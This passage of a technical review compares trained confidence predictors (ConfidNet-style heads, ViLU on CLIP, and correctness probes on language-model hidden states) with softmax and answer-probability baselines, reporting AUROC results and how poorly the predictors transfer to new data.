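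The proposed explanation is that the two kinds of network arrange their features differently. By the end of training, VGG-13's features for images of the same class were tightly clustered, and its output weights were aligned with the class averages. Both effects were much weaker in the fine-tuned transformers. On a measure of this alignment where zero is perfect, VGG-13 scored between 0.03 and 0.13 and the transformers between 0.85 and 1.27.

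The researchers also used such measurements to predict which scores would suit a new network. Rules learned on VGG-13 worked well on ResNet-18, another convolutional network. On fine-tuned transformers and on 47 ImageNet models, the shortlists they produced did about as well as random ones of the same length. Like these rules, a confidence head depends on how features are arranged, so its success on VGG-13 is weak evidence of how well it will do on a transformer.

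### Large pretrained models

Jain and colleagues also added their scorer to Plex, a large pretrained image model, and fine-tuned it to detect eye disease in retinal photographs. Accuracy rose from 97.2% to 97.7% at 20% coverage and from 89.9% to 90.3% at full coverage. On photographs from another country, it rose from 92.5% to 93.0% at 20% coverage and from 88.1% to 88.9% at full coverage. The weighted training also improved the classifier itself, so only part of the gain at 20% coverage can come from better ranking.

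*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) reports a much larger benefit from a trained predictor, though not in classification. VGGT is a large pretrained network that estimates three-dimensional geometry from photographs and produces confidence values. On difficult pairs of photographs, these values predicted errors of more than 50 pixels with an AUROC of 79.7%. A separate predictor trained on VGGT's internal features reached 93.2%, but one trained on all of VGGT's outputs reached only 77.7%. The features evidently contained information about failure that was missing from the outputs. On a second model, the model's own confidence values reached 62.2% and a predictor trained on its features reached 88.7%.

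In image classification, the features seem to add much less. Shin and Kim combined softmax response with a measure of how unusual an image's features are for the predicted class. Their method, CANARY, needs no training beyond choosing the weight of each part on validation images. It raised the average failure AUROC under shift from 85.4% to 85.5% on ViT-B/16, and from 83.2% to 84.1% on EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network. The improvement was tiny, but CANARY matched or beat softmax response on nearly all the shifted test sets, which no learned score in FD-Shifts came close to doing. A trained head might find information that this measure misses, but Shin and Kim did not test one.

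### Classes, accuracy and architecture

Luo and colleagues tested four pairings of classifier and confidence estimator, all with 1,000 classes, which partly separates the effects of changing each network. Replacing the ResNet classifier with the more accurate ViT lowered the TCP predictor's failure AUROC by six to seven points, whichever network estimated confidence. This is consistent with the shortage of training errors that limits ConfidNet. Replacing ResNet with ViT as the confidence estimator for the same classifier raised AUROC by four to five points with TCP and by six to nine with the steep slope loss.

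The transformer was better at predicting whether a classifier's answer was correct, and correctness was harder to predict for the more accurate classifier. But the two classifiers also differed in architecture, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. The ResNet-50 classifier was also unusually weak, with 68.7% accuracy against about 75% for the networks of Jain and colleagues.

Shin and Kim come closer to isolating the effect of classifier quality. Their two versions of ViT-B/16 have the same architecture, classes and pretraining data. Under shift, CANARY raised failure AUROC by 0.08 points for the version with the better softmax ranking and by 0.42 for the other. The same pattern appeared when they changed only the transformer's size. CANARY matched or beat softmax response on all 77 shifted sets with the small version, 74 with the medium one and 66 with the large one,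 whose accuracy was close to the ceiling. If trained heads follow the same pattern, they help least with the best classifiers.

Architecture seems to matter less for softmax response itself. Under shift, it averaged 85.4% on ViT-B/16 and 85.3% on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, but two points lower on EfficientNet-B4, which is also convolutional. In the comparison across training methods, the transformers had pretraining that VGG-13 lacked, so the differences in their features may come from pretraining rather than the transformer design.

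The effect of the number of classes is the hardest to isolate. Jain and colleagues found that Deep Gamblers beat softmax response by 0.4 points on ImageNet-100 and by 0.7 on full ImageNet, so having ten times as many classes did not remove its advantage. But the network also changed, from VGG-16 to ResNet-50, and accuracy fell from 86% to 75%. A cleaner experiment would keep the same ImageNet photographs and network, merge the 1,000 classes into broader groups, and adjust training time until accuracy matched.

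## Confidence heads on language and vision-language models

A confidence head like ConfidNet's can also be trained on models that answer questions or match pictures to text. There, trained predictors often outperform the model's own probabilities by much more than ConfidNet did on small photographs, but most of that advantage disappears when the task changes.

### Matching pictures to words

A vision-language model such as CLIP converts pictures and short texts into lists of numbers called embeddings. It is trained on captioned web images to give matching pictures and texts similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its embedding with those of the class names and applies softmax to the similarities. The highest resulting probability is CLIP's softmax response. The user can supply any class names without training CLIP on those classes.

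Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, trained heads on a frozen CLIP model. (One of them, Nicolas Thome, also worked on ConfidNet.) Their baseline in the style of ConfidNet sees only the image embedding and learns by squared error to predict the model's loss. The ViLU head also receives the embedding of the predicted class name, along with a weighted average of the embeddings of all the candidate names. It learns from right-or-wrong labels. The table gives failure AUROC in per cent:

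| Data | Softmax response | Image-only head | ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.9 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 91.5 |
| Flowers102 (kinds of flower) | 86.6 | 90.5 | 98.7 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds of cat and dog) | 87.2 | 84.1 | 94.4 |
| ImageNet | 80.8 | 78.7 | 89.5 |
| CC12M (choosing the right caption out of 1,024) | 88.8 | 74.4 | 95.2 |

ViLU ranked first on all thirteen classification sets and all three caption sets. The image-only head often did worse than softmax response, probably because an image embedding doesn't show which answers are available. A head can learn the alternatives during training if the list of classes is fixed, but with captions the alternatives change from one batch to the next. Adding the embedding of the predicted text raised failure AUROC from 78.7% to 88.8% on ImageNet and from 74.0% to 88.9% on CC12M.

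The training target also mattered. With all of ViLU's inputs, a head trained to predict the loss reached 84.8% on ImageNet, while one trained on right-or-wrong labels reached 88.6%. This fits the theoretical expectation that binary labels do better when errors are common, since CLIP misclassified about 37% of the images on average across the thirteen datasets. However, the comparison changes the loss function as well as the target, as Corbière and colleagues' comparison did.

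A confidence head on CLIP also avoids ConfidNet's shortage of representative training errors. CLIP was not trained on the labels of these data sets, so its mistakes on their training images should resemble its mistakes on their test images. Lafon and colleagues found that ViLU needed only 2.5% of the ImageNet training images to beat softmax response.

But those labels also make the comparison uneven. A head trained on thousands of labelled flowers could learn to recognise the flowers itself and flag CLIP's answer whenever the two disagree. To measure how much of the gain comes from this, one could train an ordinary classifier on the same embeddings and labels and use its disagreement with CLIP as the confidence score. The paper includes no such baseline.

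### ViLU on other data

ViLU's advantage nearly vanished when Lafon and colleagues trained it on web captions and tested it on twelve classification data sets. They measured the share of errors accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions. Heads trained separately on each data set cut this share from 70.6% to about 30%, but the head trained on web captions cut it only from 70.5% to 68.6%, even though it also received the softmax response as an input.

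ViLU lost to softmax response on four of the twelve sets in Lafon and colleagues' table, although they write that it won on all twelve. Most of the average gain comes from Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, where the share of errors accepted fell from 68.7% to 48.8%. Without that set, the average lead is 0.3 points. The image-only head did worse than softmax response on every set and accepted 89.1% of errors on average, compared with 95% for random scores.

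A milder change reduced performance less. On ImageNet, a ViLU head trained on that dataset accepted 47.4% of errors, compared with 71.3% for softmax response. The head kept most of its lead on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set with the same classes, where the figures were 54.8% and 71.7%. On sketches of the same classes, it did slightly worse than softmax response, accepting 73.1% of errors compared with 70.9%. Fine-tuning the head on five labelled sketches per class, or about 5,000 in all, lowered its figure to 54.4%.

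Training on more varied data brought limited gains. Lafon and colleagues trained one head on the combined training sets of all twelve classification tasks. It accepted 63.1% of errors on average and did worse than softmax response on five of the tasks it was trained on. *FailSAE* (2026) takes a related approach with CLIP-type models. Its training data include errors on unfamiliar and deliberately manipulated images, and the predictor is trained to tell these kinds of error apart. Such training can only cover the kinds of shift that people anticipate and collect data for.

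### Predicting whether a language model can answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states, and a probe that predicts whether the model's output is correct does the same job as a confidence head.

An early large test came from the AI company Anthropic. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, added a head that reads only the question and predicts whether the model will answer it correctly. For the labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question and checked which were right. They fine-tuned the whole language model together with the head, so their predictor was far larger than ConfidNet's. The table shows how well it separated questions that the largest model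 usually got right from the others, as AUROC in per cent:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 86.4 | 87.3 |
| Arithmetic | 92.8 | 98.7 |
| Missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 60.6 | 85.3 |
| Short Python programs | 68.7 | 88.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 62.4 | 75.2 |

The predictor trained on trivia did better than chance on every task, but far worse on three of the four new tasks than on trivia. More varied training helped even on school mathematics, which was in neither training set. Thresholds transferred badly. On LAMBADA, the predictor trained on trivia gave low scores to nearly all the questions, so a threshold chosen on trivia would have rejected almost all of them.

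Such a predictor may be learning how hard a question is in general rather than what a particular model gets wrong. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same size, A and B, trained on different text. Predictors built on A and on B both scored 86.3% at predicting A's correctness. For B's correctness, the predictor built on B scored 87.2% and the one built on A scored 84.6%. Most of the signal was therefore common to both models.

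*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with newer models. A predictor trained on the past answers of several language models also worked for models outside its training set, and a model had no noticeable advantage in predicting its own correctness. Changing the model may therefore do less harm than changing the subject, at least when the predictor can read the question. A ConfidNet head depends more on its classifier because it starts from that network's features.

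The text written so far can also help predict errors. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested answers that had not yet stated a result after 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 75.8%, while a classifier based on word frequencies in the same text reached 64.1%. A fine-tuned language model predicted correctness from the text better than the word-frequency classifier did, and the probe did not clearly outperform it.

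### Answer probability as a baseline

The nearest equivalent of softmax response for a language model is the probability it gives to its own answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. Unlike a class probability, this product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.60, and a hundred give 0.006, so a long correct answer can score far below a short wrong one. The model may also split its probability between several wordings of the same answer.

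Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, showed how much depends on where one looks. In the response "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" decides whether the answer is right. They labelled responses mainly by comparing them automatically with reference answers, then trained linear probes on single hidden states. Their strongest untrained baseline used the lowest raw score (logit) of any token. These are AUROCs in per cent for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

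| Task | Lowest score, whole response | Lowest score, answer tokens | Probe, last token | Probe, answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 63 | 75 | 71 | 85 |
| Pronouns and gender stereotypes (Winobias) | 59 | 53 | 82 | 92 |
| Mathematics | 51 | 71 | 74 | 92 |

On trivia, the best probe led by 22 points when the baseline used the whole response, but by only 10 when both used the answer tokens. With Llama 3 8B, the lead on trivia was 4 points, 83% against 79%. On Winobias, the baseline was close to chance, so the probe had much more room to improve on it. ConfidNet rarely had that much room in its original tests, because softmax response was already a strong baseline.

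### Changing the questions

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes on question answering and summarising. They kept the test data fixed and made the training data less and less similar to it. An automatic measure of factual agreement with a reference text supplied the correctness labels. Their metric is 1 for a perfect ordering of the answers and 0 for a random one. The table shows a simple probe on the middle layer, averaged over the tokens of the response, for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B:

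| Probe's training data | Llama, short answers | Gemma, short answers | Llama, long answers | Gemma, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data set as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Several other data sets, from both tasks | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One other data set, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several data sets, different task | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| One data set, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
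| None (answer probability) | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

For short answers, the probe beat answer probability only on Llama, and only when the training and test data matched. Stacey and colleagues tested ten other trained or partly trained scores, and only one beat answer probability after a change of data, by 0.02 under the mildest change. For long answers, answer probability was useless and the probe had a real advantage on the data set it was trained on, but most of that advantage disappeared on other data sets.

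The size of the loss depends on how correctness is measured. On Llama's short answers, the probe trained on several data sets from a different task kept 56% of its original score. When a language model judged the test answers instead, the probe kept 71%.

Orgad and colleagues had already found that probes moved between ten data sets rarely beat the untrained baseline, even though the test favoured the probes. The researchers chose the layer and token that worked best on the target data, and they counted a probe that ranked answers in reverse order as a success. Probes did transfer between some tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. But *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports substantial losses even between similar question-answering sets. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware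 Attention Heads* (2025), trained detectors performed well below the paper's own untrained score when the test data set was left out of their training.

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) reported more favourable results. It trained heads to find false claims in biographies written by a language model, and the heads also beat untrained methods on other subjects. Stacey and colleagues retested this design on short answers with Llama. One version scored 0.63 on its own data set but between 0.08 and 0.24 on the others, well below the scores for answer probability. The two results need not conflict, because the original test changed the subject but kept much the same kind of text, and it scored single claims instead of whole answers.

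Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, also found good transfer between factual subjects. Their probe measures whether the hidden state at the end of a question is closer to the average for questions the model got right or for those it got wrong. They trained it on trivia for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. AUROC was 73–83% on trivia, 73–88% on which country a city is in, 68–83% on birth years and 59–77% on Olympic medals. On school mathematics it was only 50–60%.

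For comparison, they trained a classifier on embeddings of the question from a separate model. It beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but lost to it on cities, birth years and simple arithmetic for all six. So the hidden states carried information that transferred better than the wording of the question. The study did not compare the probe with the model's own answer probabilities, which require no extra training. An AUROC of 75% on a new subject is well above chance but could still be worse than what those probabilities achieve.

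### Why the probes stop working

Stacey and colleagues found that probes trained and tested on each data set separately still worked, so the hidden states did contain information about correctness on the new task. The probes failed to transfer because the relationship between hidden states and correctness changed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) likewise found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common, and that mixtures of probes did not transfer reliably either.

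A shortage of examples does not seem to explain the poor transfer either. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues needed only 2,560 trivia questions to match the result from 48,540, and performance on school mathematics stayed near chance however many they used. Stacey and colleagues saw similar results with two or four times as much training data. ConfidNet's inventors attributed some of its limits to the scarcity of training errors, but language models make plenty of errors on questions they were not fitted to answer. This supply of errors has not been enough to make probes transfer. It plausibly explains why they do well on their own data sets, though none of these studies varied the share of errors to check.

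The variety of the training data matters more than its amount. On short answers, probes trained on several data sets from both tasks did better on a new data set than probes trained on one data set from the same task (0.46 against 0.26 for Llama). *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) had already proposed training on many data sets for this reason.

The choice of layer also affects how well a probe generalises. For Llama's short answers, middle-layer and last-layer probes scored 0.63 and 0.54 when the training and test data matched, but 0.35 and −0.14 after training on several data sets from a different task. Testing only on matching data would have shown little of the last layer's weakness. ConfidNet's head also uses features from near the end of the network, so the same comparison is worth making on image classifiers.

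Some probes are applied to the question before the model has worked out an answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) suggests that the signal these probes rely on becomes less accessible when the model reasons more before answering. This may contribute to the poor results on school mathematics, but it can't be the whole explanation, since probes trained on that data set itself did reasonably well.

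Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tested whether probes learn shortcuts. If a model's wrong trivia answers tend to be longer, for instance, a probe can score well by measuring length, but it will fail where that pattern doesn't hold. To prevent this, they appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was accurate. They balanced the examples so that right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, which meant that length alone couldn't predict whether the word was accurate.

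They trained both kinds of probe on trivia with three small models. Each cell gives the AUROC in per cent with ordinary right-or-wrong labels and then with the new labels:

| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval (general questions) | PopQA (obscure subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.9 → 75.9 | 65.4 → 74.5 | 54.1 → 65.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.2 → 68.7 | 69.4 → 71.0 | 64.2 → 67.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61.5 → 73.2 | 60.7 → 67.8 | 58.5 → 57.3 |

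Scores for Gemma and Llama are lower on trivia and higher elsewhere, as one would expect if the new labels removed shortcuts. Qwen's large gain on trivia needs another explanation. The new method also reads the hidden state at a different token, the added word, which may lead the model to process whether the answer is true. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the effect of the labels from that of the token. Their main comparisons include other probes but not answer probability.

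Stacey and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, a combined score that relies less on the probe and more on answer probability as an example gets further from the probe's training data. On Llama's short answers it scored 0.66 on matching data, 0.61 after training on several other data sets and 0.57 under the larger changes, and it never did worse than answer probability alone. On Gemma it fell slightly behind answer probability under the mildest change, scoring 0.61 against 0.64. For long answers the method had no reliable score to fall back on, and its results after a change of data stayed between −0.10 and 0.03.
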